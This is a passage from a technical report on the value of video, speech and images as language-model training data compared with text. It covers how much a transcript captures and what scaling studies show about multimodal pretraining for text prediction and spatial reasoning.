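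People born blind provide a more direct test. In a comment on *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes estimates that over 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain is visual. If the value of data were proportional to its volume, losing that much should be devastating. Yet people born blind are just as intelligent and capable as anyone else, except at tasks that depend directly on sight. This shows that a learner can get most of the same understanding from far less data of other kinds, including language. It doesn't show that vision teaches nothing, because blind people learn about space and objects by touch, and about colours and distant things from what others tell them.

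## Judging what a transcript leaves out

A transcript can keep nearly everything a recording teaches about language, but loses almost all of what it teaches about sight and tone of voice. No study seems to have measured how much of the total a transcript keeps for recorded video as a whole. Researchers have measured parts of it, and their results suggest that spoken words contribute far more to predicting text than their token count implies.

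### The transcript's share of the value

The transcript's share is the improvement a model gets from training on transcripts, divided by the improvement it gets from training on the full recordings:

share = improvement from transcripts ÷ improvement from full recordings

The share of a recording's training value that its transcript captures is the improvement from training on transcripts divided by the improvement from training on the full recordings, which include the transcripts. Both improvements are measured against the same model trained on neither. The share can differ between abilities, so it has to be reported for a particular one. For example, if transcripts lower a model's loss on held-out text by 0.003 and full recordings lower it by 0.004, the share for text prediction is 75%. If the same transcripts raise the model's score at naming objects in photographs by one point and the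 full recordings raise it by ten, the share for that ability is 10%.

In a recorded mathematics lecture, the speaker states the theorem and talks through the proof, so the transcript contains most of what a model needs to learn to predict text about the theorem. But it doesn't show which terms the lecturer is pointing at when they say "this term cancels that one", and it can't teach a model to read handwritten equations.

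A cooking video splits its information more evenly between speech and picture. The cook usually names the ingredients, quantities and times, as a written recipe does. But "until it looks like this" is useless without the picture, and few cooks describe how they hold the knife. The transcript might supply most of what a model needs to answer questions about recipes, but little of what it needs to judge from a photograph whether the onions are done.

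A silent street scene has no transcript, so the transcript's share is zero for anything a model learns from the footage, such as how people move through a crowd. If the footage doesn't improve text prediction, the share for that ability is undefined because there is no improvement to take a share of.

### Why token counts don't give the share

The quickest estimate uses the rates from the previous sections. Speech carries about 3 text tokens a second, and the picture counts as 22 to 30, so

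3 ÷ 30 = 10% and 3 ÷ 22 ≈ 14%

Strictly, the full recording contains the speech as well as the picture, which lowers the result to between 9 and 12%.

The estimate depends almost entirely on how many tokens you count for the picture. If a second of video counts as only 3 tokens, as a comparison of file sizes suggested, the transcript holds half the total. If an encoder turns each frame into 1,024 tokens, the transcript of the same recording holds 0.3%.

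Token counts don't measure how much a model learns from the picture, so a better rate wouldn't solve the problem. Villalobos and colleagues raise the possibility that nearly all the useful information in a video is in the speech, but they don't test it. Their token counts are consistent with the transcript containing close to 100% of that information, or 10%.

### What tone and timing add to the words

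A transcript leaves out prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and pauses of speech, but some of it can be worked out from the text. In *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text*, Wolf, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) measured the pitch, loudness and length of each word, and the pause after it, in 585 hours of English audiobooks. They then trained language models to predict these features from the text. Every feature was partly predictable, and nearly all were more predictable from the whole sentence than from the word alone. The whole sentence gave more than twice as much information as the word alone about how strongly the word stood out from those just before it.

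The models couldn't predict all of the prosody, and Wolf's team didn't determine what the rest conveyed. It could be meaning that the words leave out, or just the habits of a particular reader. The team addressed this in two later projects by studying what a listener can learn from prosody about a specific property of a sentence.

In *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) tested three such properties: sarcasm, emotion, and whether a sentence is a question. For sarcasm, they used 690 lines from television comedies, half of them sarcastic. For emotion, they used a large collection of podcast speech in which each clip had one of ten emotion labels. For questions, they took about 19,000 sentences from the same podcasts, around half of which were questions. For each property, they trained one set of models on the sound and another on the words, then calculated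 how much each reduced the uncertainty about the right label. They measured the reduction in bits, where one bit is enough to settle an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

For sarcasm and emotion, the sound gave more than ten times as much information as the words. For questions it gave 2.4 times as much, because English word order often shows that a sentence is a question. Dividing the information in the words by the information in the sound gives something like the transcript's share:

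| What the model had to identify | Share of the information that is in the words | Information only in the sound |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | under 10% | 0.20 bits |
| Emotion | under 10% | 0.46 bits |
| Whether the sentence is a question | about 42% | 0.38 bits |

A real transcript would do better on all three. Yadavalli and colleagues used question marks to label which sentences were questions, then removed the punctuation, so a correctly punctuated transcript would have given the right label every time. They also showed the models one sentence at a time. "I really enjoyed that" is ambiguous alone, but obviously sarcastic after a complaint about a four-hour delay. Even the sound removed only about a fifth of the uncertainty about sarcasm and emotion, so either the sentence and the voice lacked most of the information needed to determine the label, or the models couldn't find it.

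The result is the opposite for grammar. The timing of speech carries about a tenth as much information about a sentence's grammatical structure as the words do. In *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure*, Min, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict that structure from the words, the timing, or both, using 298,000 sentences from unscripted conversations and 44,000 from audiobooks. For the conversations, the models had 37.2 nats of uncertainty about each sentence's structure without either input. Knowing how long each word lasted reduced this to 33.7 nats, knowing the pauses reduced it to 35.1, and knowing the words themselves reduced it to 5.25.

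Adding timing to the words brought no improvement, and the uncertainty rose slightly, to 5.30 nats with word length and 5.27 with pauses. Extra information can't actually make a structure more uncertain, so the rise means the models combined the two inputs imperfectly and may have missed a small benefit. The part that handles words had already learned from a large amount of text, whereas Min and colleagues built the timing part from scratch. They also didn't test pitch or loudness. Still, if timing added much to the words, some benefit should have appeared in 298,000 sentences.

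Prosody has been compared to an error-correcting code, which repeats part of a message in case some of it gets lost. The repetition helps a listener in a noisy room, or a baby who doesn't know the words yet, but a language model trained on accurate transcripts has little need for it. Losing prosody therefore probably does little harm to text prediction, though it matters a great deal for a voice assistant that has to notice when a caller is upset.

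### Learning language from sound alone

Training directly on sound might make up for a shortage of text if sound held a lot of useful information that transcripts lack. So far, models learn language much more slowly from sound than from text. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (Cuervo and Marxer, 2024) is the standard comparison. It trained more than 50 models on recorded English with no text. The largest had 823 million parameters, and the data totaled 160,000 hours. The models learned to predict sound tokens drawn from a list of 500.

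Cuervo and Marxer tested the models on three tasks and compared them with Pythia, a family of text models. In the first, the model had to give a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. In the others, it had to prefer the real ending of a short story to an ending from a different story, or to one on the same topic that made no sense. For both kinds of model, performance rose as a power of training compute until it began to level off:

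Q ∝ C^γ

Q is performance, C is compute, and a higher γ means faster improvement. The last column of the table follows from the two exponents.

| Task | γ for text | γ for speech | Extra compute for speech to match a tenfold increase for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical sentence | 0.066 | 0.021 | about 1,400-fold |
| Ending on the right topic | 0.039 | 0.025 | about 36-fold |
| Ending that makes sense | 0.046 | 0.017 | about 500-fold |

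Cuervo and Marxer found that speech models improve up to three orders of magnitude more slowly with compute than text models do. The gap widens with scale rather than staying at a factor of 1,000, because a speech model needs another 1,400-fold increase in compute to match each further tenfold increase for a text model. Their best speech model chose the grammatical sentence 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The largest Pythia text model in the comparison, with eight times the parameters, scored 80%.

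The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sound, because the text models were trained on different material and much more of it. A cleaner test would be to transcribe the same 160,000 hours, which would give about 1.8 billion text tokens, and train text models on the transcripts.

Part of the handicap comes from how the models encode speech. An hour of speech came to about 68,000 sound tokens, while its transcript came to 11,000 text tokens. The speech models could process 2,050 tokens at a time, which is less than two minutes of speech, or about a dozen sentences. Cuervo and Marxer suspected that this was too short to learn how events in an audiobook follow from one another. They used a speech synthesizer to record 72,000 hours of very short children's stories, and models trained on these understood stories better than those trained on the same amount of audiobooks. But when they merged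 the sound tokens into longer units to fit in more speech, the results got worse.

Larger audio models have not removed the gap. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models with Interleaved Semantic, Acoustic, and Text Tokens* (2026) reports that the optimal amount of training data grows as compute to the power of 0.579, faster than the 0.5 usual for text. The optimal ratio rises from about 13 tokens per parameter at 10²⁰ FLOP to a projected 58 at 10²³. The paper attributes this to the small amount of information in each audio token. It uses 100 tokens per second of audio, which is more than 30 for every token of transcript.

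*Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate continuous sound representations instead of choosing tokens from a list. For these models, the best ratio of data to parameters falls as compute grows. The largest has 16 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as Cuervo and Marxer's, and produces expressive speech in several voices and languages, but it still can't stay coherent for long. The paper concludes that catching up with text models will take better ways of representing speech, or training on speech and text together, not just more scale.

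According to *Scaling Spoken Language Models with Syllabic Speech Tokenization* (2025), practically all modern speech models trained on millions of hours either start from a finished text model or include text in training. In *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (2026), speech-only models produced continuations with much higher perplexity than text models did, and having the model generate text alongside the speech closed much of the gap. Adding text barely changed the patterns of individual speech sounds, so the speech-only models had already learned how English sounds, but they were much worse at choosing what to say. The gap was largest on prompts from web text, possibly because names of people and places are hard to learn by ear.

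Even a model trained on both speech and text does better with text. In *Latent Speech-Text Transformer* (2025), a model with 1.8 billion parameters picked the most plausible of four continuations of a passage 46.3% of the time when the passages were written and 39.0% when they were spoken. The model had trained on twice as much text as speech, which accounts for some of the difference. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that take in speech directly consistently do worse on tests of meaning than pipelines, which transcribe the speech first and pass the text to a language model. Pipelines do better even though transcription discards all the prosody. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) mentions one proposed reason for the gap, that speech sequences are longer, with less meaning in each part.

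Taken literally, these results put the transcript's share above 100% when compared with training on sound alone. The sound also contains the words, so this reflects the limits of current training methods more than the content of the recordings. This is why the calculation counts the transcript as part of the full recording. Better audio methods could still find something useful in the sound, but existing ones give little reason to expect that it would improve text prediction by much.

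### Separating words from pictures in questions about video

A transcript loses more by omitting the picture than by omitting the tone of voice. One way to measure the loss of the picture is to have the same model answer questions about a video with the subtitles alone, the frames alone, or both. A fourth run with only the question is just as important, since some answers are easy to guess.

Suppose a model scores 40% with only the question, 60% with the subtitles, 55% with the frames and 70% with both. The subtitles alone add 20 of the 30 points that the full video adds, or two-thirds, and the frames alone add 15, or half. These shares total more than 100% because some answers appear in both the subtitles and the frames, for example when a cook says "add the butter" while adding it. Without the question-only run, someone might divide 60 by 70 and conclude that the subtitles hold 86% of the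 value.

Models guess well enough to complicate judgments about what a transcript leaves out. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models what was visible in a picture without giving them the picture. Some pointed out that there was no image, but many chose an answer, and one described a street with buildings and trees. Before the usual training with images, the team also trained models on questions about images with the images removed. This made the models better at answering from what they already knew. It raised their average score on visual tests by about 0.9 points, with scores on knowledge questions rising by about two points and scores on reading text and charts in images falling by nearly one.

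The result also depends heavily on which questions the test writers choose. Subtitles will look nearly sufficient if most questions are about what people said, and nearly useless if most are about visual details such as the colour of a car. These tests also measure what helps a model answer questions about a video it has been given, which may differ from what helps it learn. A model might need the frames to say which drawer the keys are in, yet learn nothing of lasting use from training on them. The scores are therefore better evidence about what a finished model should have as input than about what developers should train on.

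### What text already teaches about the visual world

Written text already contains some of what a model could learn from pictures. Language models never trained on images can write programs that draw recognizable scenes. Han and colleagues cite work in which vision models trained on such drawings then worked on real photographs.

To find out which text is responsible, Han's team trained language models on text alone, then attached a vision encoder to each. Every model then got the same small amount of further training, on a million captioned images and 3.5 million instruction examples, 2 million of them with images. Any differences in the models' scores on 16 visual tests therefore had to come from the text used in the first stage.

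Models trained on more text generally got better visual scores, at sizes from 340 million to 13 billion parameters and with up to 100 billion tokens of text. In 3-billion-parameter models trained on 30 billion tokens, scores kept rising as the share of code, mathematics and science increased to 75%. Adding text that describes how things look helped at first, but adding more soon made no difference. In a search for the best mixture, the top one had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description and averaged 32.7% on the visual tests, while the worst averaged 30.7%.

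The team then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. The one trained on more reasoning text scored 38.6% on the visual tests, against 37.3% for the one trained on a mixture chosen for language performance. These differences are modest, but the experiments show that skills learned from text carry over to pictures. Every model had trained on some images before the tests, so the experiments don't measure how much a model can do from text alone.

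The skills that carry over from text are mostly reasoning skills. When Han and colleagues removed perception examples from the image training, scores fell most on reading text in images and on general questions about what a picture shows. Removing reasoning examples made less difference. They also tried three vision encoders, and more reasoning text improved the reasoning-heavy scores in much the same way with each, while perception scores followed no common pattern. A model can apparently learn from text how to reason about a diagram, but it needs images to learn to read the diagram accurately.

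An earlier paper, *I can't believe there's no images!* (Gu, Clark and Kembhavi, 2022), went further in removing images. It trained models on text alone to write captions and answer visual questions, then tested them on real images. The models performed nearly as well as ones trained on images. This worked because a pair of encoders gave similar vectors to a picture and a sentence describing it, so a model trained on the sentence's vector could later accept the picture's. The encoders had learned this match from captioned images, so the experiment shows that a model can learn the language part of a visual task without pictures if another network has already learned the visual part from them.

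The gains from visual descriptions level off early, perhaps because a small amount of description teaches a model most of what it needs to know about appearances. In that case, images and video would add little. Or perhaps there is a limit to what description can teach, and the rest has to come from images and video. The results on perception favour the second explanation for tasks that involve looking at an image. The first is more plausible for text prediction, because the text a model has to predict contains only what people wrote about what they saw.

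### Value to a model already trained on web text

The share discussed so far measures total value, which is how much a recording would improve a model that had no other source for the same knowledge. Developers who are short of text want to know the marginal value, which is how much the recording adds to a model already trained on tens of trillions of tokens. The two can differ greatly. A video of a cat landing on its feet would teach a lot to a model with no other data on the subject, but it would probably add little to a model trained on web text, which includes many written accounts of cats doing this.

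Existing data may already cover some of what a transcript contains, so the transcript's share of a video's marginal value can be higher or lower than its share of the total. Suppose a cooking video has ten units of value, six in the words and four only in the picture. The transcript's share of the total is 60%. If existing recipes already cover five of the six units in the words and two of the four in the picture, the words add one unit and the picture adds two, so the transcript's share of the marginal value is a third. For a talk about unpublished research, the transcript's share might rise instead, because nobody has written the words down yet and footage of a speaker at a lectern adds little.

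*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that text and images overlap. The researchers trained models from scratch on a fixed 50 billion tokens of image data and added between zero and 200 billion tokens of ordinary text. Each increase in text improved all four categories of visual understanding, with the largest relative gains on knowledge questions and on reading text and charts. The models also became better at generating images without a caption. However, the models with more text trained for longer, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than from information in the text about the visual world.

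These experiments show that text can supply part of what a model would otherwise have to learn from images. They don't settle whether the reverse is true. The overlap implies that video adds less to a model already trained on text than it would without the text, and that what it adds is concentrated in things people rarely write down. These include how to hold a tool, how dough feels to work with (as far as a picture can show it), and ordinary sights that people don't think are worth mentioning.

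### Measuring the overall share

None of these studies gives the transcript's share for video as a whole. A forecaster can't simply average their results, because Min and colleagues measured information about grammar, Yadavalli's team measured information about sarcasm and emotion, and Han's team measured scores on visual tests. At most, the studies support a rough judgement for each ability. For text prediction, the transcript's share is probably well above the 10 to 14% that token counts give, since the words contain the grammar and most of the stated facts, and models learn language far better from text than from sound. For recognizing objects or emotions, it could easily be below 10%.

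Measuring directly what transcripts leave out would require training at least three models of the same design: one on ordinary text alone, one on the same text plus transcripts of a large random sample of videos, and one on the text, the transcripts and the full recordings. Researchers would then compare the models' loss on held-out text and their scores on visual and audio tests. The sample has to be random because transcripts would capture a much higher share of the value of lectures than of street scenes. The base of ordinary text has to be large, or the experiment would measure the total value of the videos instead of what they add to text.

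The third model would also take far more compute to train. At Gemini's rate of 263 tokens a second, an hour of video comes to about 950,000 tokens, roughly 86 times as many as its transcript. The researchers would therefore have to decide whether to compare the models on the same videos or with the same compute. With the same compute, the second model could train on the transcripts of dozens of hours of video for every hour the third model processed in full, so it might perform better even if each transcript kept only a small share of the video's value.

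## Testing whether images and video improve language ability

In four studies from 2026, researchers trained models from scratch on the same text, with and without images or video, and compared how well the models predicted text. In all four, adding images or video changed text prediction very little, and the captions that came with some of them seem to have made it worse. A few skills that don't involve images or video, mostly in spatial reasoning, did improve.

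### Keeping the comparison fair

Most images on the web come with a caption or sit in the middle of an article. Adding them to the training data therefore adds text too, and that text may be better or worse than the text already there. Training on the added tokens also takes more compute. If researchers hold total compute fixed, the model with images trains on less text.

Tests of language ability have to measure loss on text without images, because a model can get better at predicting captions while ignoring the pictures. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) measured this effect on images of written text. The model's loss fell by 0.83 nats between 1 billion and 40 billion tokens of training, but replacing the real image with a uniform one never raised the loss by more than 0.11 nats, so almost all of the improvement was in language.

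Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues published the first scaling law for mixed modalities in 2023, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*. It extends the ordinary laws to the interaction between kinds of data, which can help each other or compete. The studies from 2026 measure that interaction for text and pictures, with different controls:

| Study | Active parameters | Text tokens | Tokens added | Control model |
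|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 520 billion | 520 billion of video, captioned images or a mixture | Text only |
| Wu and colleagues | up to 3 billion | 250 billion | 25, 50 or 75 billion of images with text | Text only |
| *More Than Seeing* | up to 3 billion | 250 billion | 75 billion of images with text | Same data with the images blanked out |
| *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* | 1.5 billion | 50 billion | 12.5 to 200 billion of captioned images | Text only |

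### How large an effect to look for

The loss formula from the first section lets us compare any gain from images and video with the gain from more text. With 520 billion tokens of text, the penalty for limited data is 0.107 nats. Doubling the text would cut this by 0.024 nats, to 0.083, and lower perplexity by 2.4%, for example from 13.3 to about 13.0.

If visual tokens were as useful as text tokens, adding 520 billion of them would give the same gain. At a substitution rate of 0.1, they would be equivalent to 52 billion text tokens, and perplexity would fall only from 13.30 to 13.25. Researchers therefore have to detect differences of a few hundredths of a point, even though perplexity can also differ slightly between two training runs that differ only in their random starting values. The constants in the formula come from other models and other text, so these figures are only rough.

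### Adding video and captioned images to 520 billion tokens of text

Tong and colleagues compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of web text with models trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion multimodal tokens. For one model the extra tokens were raw video, for another they were captioned images from the web, and for another they were both, along with some video labelled with actions. The raw video was one frame a second, with no captions or sound. At 256 tokens a frame, 520 billion tokens is about 560,000 hours of video.

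They measured perplexity on held-out web text and on Notes, an internal collection that is less like the training data. Of the three mixtures, the one with video did best on both and the one with captioned images did worst. On web text, the model with video did slightly better than the model trained on text alone, but on Notes all three mixtures did slightly worse than text alone.

Tong and colleagues conclude that the harm to language comes from the captions, not from vision itself. To test this, they used a separate model to turn each passage into a vector representing its meaning, then measured how far three collections of captions were from the web text. The original web captions were closest, at a distance of 0.196, followed by captions from a stock photo library at 0.215 and captions written by an AI model at 0.286. The more distant captions raised perplexity more, especially on Notes.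 Three collections are too few to prove much, particularly as the stock photo library also has different pictures. But the explanation fits the result for video, which came with no text and did the least harm.

The design of the model may also matter. Text and visual tokens share the attention layers, where tokens exchange information, but then go through separate feed-forward layers, which hold many of the parameters. In another of the team's comparisons, separating these layers lowered text perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13. The separation stops images and text from competing for parameters, but it may also prevent some of what the model learns from images from helping it with text.

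A second experiment with the same kind of data gave mixed results. At 10²¹ FLOP, a dense model trained on text and images had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, against 13.6 for a text-only model. Among mixture-of-experts models, the text-only one did better, at 12.0 against 12.3. The 20-token rule gives about 58 billion tokens for a run of this size. By the loss formula, the dense model's gain is equivalent to training on about 30% more text, and the mixture-of-experts model's deficit to training on nearly a quarter less. So even the sign of the substitution rate seems to depend on the architecture, or on chance.

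None of this rules out a small benefit from video. If people spoke throughout those 560,000 hours, transcripts would add about 6 billion text tokens, increasing the amount of text by 1.2% and lowering perplexity by about 0.05%. The frames could have helped by the same amount without a noticeable effect in these experiments, but they took more than 80 times as many training tokens as the transcripts would have.

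### How much extra compute a mixture needs

Wu and colleagues asked how much total compute a model trained on text and images needs to reach the same text loss as a text-only model. They trained models of six sizes on mixtures with 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 multimodal tokens for each text token. For each mixture they fitted a curve of text loss against compute, assuming that the curves have the same shape and differ only in the compute needed to reach a given loss. They used loss on the training text as a substitute for loss on held-out text, which works because the models saw each token only about once.

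| Multimodal tokens per text token | Extra compute to match text-only loss | Extra compute from simply adding the multimodal tokens | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7% | 10% | 0.952 |
| 0.2 | 9.8% | 20% | 0.915 |
| 0.3 | 16.9% | 30% | 0.899 |

Γ is the total compute needed divided by the total compute available. The available amount is what a developer would spend by keeping the same model and the same text and adding the multimodal tokens. At a ratio of 0.3,

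Γ = 1.169 ÷ 1.3 = 0.899

A Γ below 1 means that the extra compute for the multimodal tokens is more than enough to offset the harm to text performance. Images still don't save compute, because matching the text-only model takes 16.9% more of it, and this percentage rises as Γ falls. The fit also doesn't guarantee that a developer could recover the text loss with the original model size and amount of text, since reaching the best loss may take a different balance of the two.

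For a developer who is short of text, Γ is more useful as a measure of the compute spent on text in the mixture, relative to the text-only run. It can be read this way because the mixture has the same proportion of multimodal tokens in both totals. At a ratio of 0.3, the model reaches the same text loss with 10% less compute spent on text. If the whole saving could come from using less text with a model of the same size, a run on 250 billion text tokens would need 25 billion fewer. About 67 billion multimodal tokens would replace them, so each multimodal token would replace nearly 0.4 text tokens.

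That would be a very good rate for images, but the multimodal tokens include captions and the text of illustrated documents, so some of the tokens that replace text are themselves text.

The benchmark scores have the same problem. The largest text-only model, with 3 billion active parameters, averaged 39.7% on 16 text tests after 125 billion tokens and 44.8% after 250 billion, a gain of 5.1 points from doubling the text. A model trained on 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion multimodal tokens averaged 46.0%, which is 1.3 points higher. If each doubling of text adds 5.1 points, 75 billion more text tokens would have added about 1.9 points, so the multimodal data seems to have raised the average about two-thirds as much as the same amount of text would have.

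But differences this small may not mean much. Adding 25 billion multimodal tokens gave 45.5%, while adding 50 billion gave 45.2%. On one spatial test in the set, the text-only model's score fell from 40.3% to 36.0% during the last 25 billion tokens of training.

### Replacing the pictures with blanks

*More Than Seeing*, a later paper by the same group, separates the effect of the images from that of the text around them. The researchers trained a matched pair of models at each of six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. They trained one model on the images as usual, and for the other they replaced every image patch with the same meaningless padding vector. Both models had the same text, including captions, in the same order, and the same number of tokens, so only the content of the images differed.

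Blanking the images changed the loss on ordinary text by between −0.095% and +0.128%, depending on the model size and the amount of training. A positive number means the images had helped. The average was −0.006%, which is practically zero. The fitted curves of text loss against compute were also nearly identical. Both had an exponent of 0.198, and they levelled off at 1.829 and 1.831.

The models had still learned to use the images. Blanking the images raised the loss on the accompanying text by 3.4% at the smallest compute budget and 8.1% at the largest. But what the models learned from the images didn't help them predict other text.

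These results give the most direct estimate of the substitution rate for images, though the papers don't calculate it. For a model with 3 billion parameters and 250 billion text tokens, the loss formula gives a loss of 2.20, of which 0.140 is the penalty for limited data. A change of −0.006% is then a loss of 0.00013 nats, equivalent to removing about 0.6 billion text tokens. Dividing by the 75 billion multimodal tokens gives

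−0.6 ÷ 75 ≈ −0.01

The extremes of the range correspond to about −0.13 and +0.19. These figures are rough because they come from applying the formula at one size to gaps measured at several sizes. The 75 billion tokens also include text, so the values per image token would be somewhat further from zero. But the average would still be close to zero and far below the 0.4 suggested by Γ.

The difference between −0.01 and 0.4 is probably due to the text that came with the images. On 15 general language tests, the models with blank images had about the same average as the models with real ones, so the real images can't explain much of the advantage that Wu and colleagues found over text-only training. That advantage more likely came from the additional text, or from chance. The two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence, though, because the largest model with images is evidently the same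 in both. Its scores match on every test throughout training.

### Better spatial reasoning from text alone

*More Than Seeing* also tested spatial reasoning with questions written entirely in words, such as which object someone reaches after a series of moves. Images did help on these questions. The largest model averaged 44.3% with real images and 39.9% with blanks. The advantage did not grow steadily with model size. It was 3.6 points at 128 million active parameters but only about 1.2 at 590 million and 874 million, and one of the six sizes had no advantage.

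The benefit was also limited to certain tasks. Averaged over the largest model's training, images raised scores by 5.2 points on planning, 3.0 on following routes and 2.9 on locating objects in a described scene. On spatial relations, geometry and everyday physical knowledge, the average difference was within 0.6 points. The tasks that benefited require a model to keep track of an arrangement as it changes.

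In the planning test, the model had to build a tower from blocks, one legal move at a time. The model with images solved 27.6% of the problems and the one with blanks solved 21.0%. The model with images broke the rules more often (882 times against 427), usually by trying to pick up a block with another on top of it. The model with blanks produced more plans in which every move was legal but the tower was unfinished (1,121 against 523). Most of its unfinished plans had too few moves to reach the goal, so part of the benefit of images may come from longer plans rather than a better understanding of space.

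Even so, these models learned most of their spatial reasoning from text. As training went from 25 billion to 325 billion tokens, the largest model's score with blank images rose from 20.8% to 39.9%. Real images then added 4.4 points. A benefit like this would barely change text loss, since only a small part of ordinary writing depends on tracking objects in space. Images could therefore be quite valuable for particular skills even if their substitution rate for general text is zero.

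### Language helps vision more than vision helps language

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, which found that adding text to a fixed amount of image data improved visual understanding, also tested whether adding images to a fixed amount of text improved language ability. The model trained on 50 billion tokens of text and up to 200 billion tokens of captioned images, which it learned to describe. As the share of images grew, the average score on 11 language tests dropped slightly, and perplexity on two collections of web text got slightly worse. Data for generating images from text neither improved nor worsened language ability.

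The paper attributes most of the harm to the language of captions, as Tong and colleagues did. In Tong's experiments with every combination of up to 100 billion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, adding text clearly improved the model's images, while adding images hardly affected its text. The two teams used similar models, the same source of web text and the same stock photo library, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated experiments would be.

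Other work also finds that learning language first helps a model learn from captioned images. In *NaViL*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on captioned images, either from scratch or starting from a finished language model. Training from scratch took more than ten times as much data to reach a similar loss. However, the loss was measured on captions, so it depended on the model's ability to write as well as its ability to see.

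Even transfer from language to vision doesn't always happen. *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (2026) used part of a fixed training budget for text alone before teaching a model to generate pictures. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the score worsened from 48.0 to 51.6 when a tenth of the budget went to text, and to 65.1 when half did. This was partly because the model trained less on images. But the pictures still didn't improve when the researchers kept all of the image training and added the text training, which took 1.5 times the compute.

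### Adding pictures to a finished language model

Developers who already have a strong language model may care more about what pictures add to it than about training from scratch. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) took a finished 1.7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and trained it further on 64 billion tokens of YouTube frames. The model learned to predict the next visual token, without captions or any other text. They then trained both this model and the original to answer questions about images, and compared the two.

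The model trained on the videos averaged 48.9% on 14 text tests, and the one that wasn't averaged 48.0%. This is not a gain over the original language model, because training on questions about images had damaged both models' reasoning and the videos only reduced the damage. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model without video training lost 23.5 points and the one with it lost 18.6. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a model already trained on visual tokens has to change less when it learns to answer questions about them. Training the model to predict a caption of the next frame instead of the frame lowered the text average by 1.5 points, which is further evidence that captions are the harmful part.

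Pictures of document pages are the main exception to these weak results. In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) continued training four existing models on scientific papers. They trained one version of each model on text extracted by software and another on images of the pages, where it learned to predict the next patch of the image. After the same final training on written answers, the versions trained on page images did better in all 16 comparisons, which covered four text-only reasoning tests for each model. On a set of difficult science questions, for example, Llama 3.1 scored 39.7% without the papers, 43.9% with the extracted text and 47.1% with the page images.

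The images also took fewer tokens, about 20 billion compared with 80 billion for the extracted text. Judged by these tests rather than by text loss, one visual token replaced at least four text tokens. Developers have already begun to use the method. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, describes page images as a lightweight addition to the model's ordinary text training.

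Training on page images is quite different from learning language by watching video, because the images contain the words of the papers, along with equations, tables and figures that text extraction can garble or lose. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the test material by how much visual structure it had, page images gave no advantage on the mostly textual part and a growing advantage as figures, equations and tables became more common. This suggests a better way to use PDFs, but not that ordinary photographs would have the same effect. A forecaster who already counts the text of the PDFs would be double-counting if they added the page images.

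### How little pixels seem to replace

I infer from these experiments that pixels barely substitute for text in improving general language ability, but no study has measured this at the scale of a leading model. The best estimate of the substitution rate for ordinary images is about zero, and the evidence for video is consistent with a rate slightly above or below zero. Most of the apparent benefit of multimodal data for language seems to come from the text in it. Page images are an exception to the low substitution rate because their pixels are mostly writing.

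The most obvious weakness in the evidence is that the models are small and were trained on relatively little data. The largest has 3 billion active parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion. No model in the four studies trained on more than about 2 trillion tokens, images included, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion. A small model may not have enough capacity left after learning from text to store what it could learn from images. However, *More Than Seeing* found that the effect of images on text loss stayed near zero as its models grew 40-fold, so there is no sign yet that the effect increases with size. It trained each of these models only once, though.

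The data were mostly still images. Of the four studies, only the one by Tong and colleagues used much video, and it sampled one frame a second, which can show that a cup has fallen but little of how it fell. Hwang and colleagues used one frame every five seconds. None of these experiments included sound. Video might teach more about cause and effect at a higher frame rate, but it would take many more tokens.

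Text was never scarce in these experiments, and that may be their most important limitation for the forecast. Tong's models had about 350 text tokens per parameter, over 17 times the standard ratio, so more data of any kind could add only a little. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, the models with 50 billion text tokens had about 33 per parameter, and images still didn't help them predict text, but these models never had to repeat text either. A developer who has run out of new text would have to choose between repeating it and adding images or video. According to the formula that Muennighoff's team fitted, a repeated token is worth half a fresh one after about 11 repeats and 0.05 of one after about 46. If the substitution rate for video turned out to be 0.05, video would become the better use of compute only after about 46 repeats, or sooner if repetition starts to do harm,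 as Kim and colleagues found it can.

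## Testing whether training on images and video scales on its own terms

Training on images and video does little to help a model predict text, but developers may still want to do it to teach a model about the visible world. More visual data keeps lowering a model's loss on images. Models trained on a million or more hours of video can recognize movements, anticipate what someone will do next and help a robot arm pick up a cup. But in the few experiments that measure the effect of adding more video, the gains have been small or have stopped early.

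### How fast the need for visual data grows

Tong and colleagues measured how a developer should split a growing compute budget when one model learns both text and images. At each of several budgets they trained models of different sizes, giving the larger ones fewer tokens so that the compute stayed the same, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. They did this once for the loss on held-out web text and once for the loss on held-out pictures. For dense models, the best number of parameters N and the best number of tokens D grew with compute C as follows:

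text: N ∝ C^0.47 and D ∝ C^0.53

images: N ∝ C^0.37 and D ∝ C^0.63

For text, the best split of compute between model size and data is close to the even one that Hoffmann's team found. For images, the best split uses more data and a smaller model. With a thousand times the compute, the best amount of text grows 39-fold and the best amount of image data grows 78-fold.

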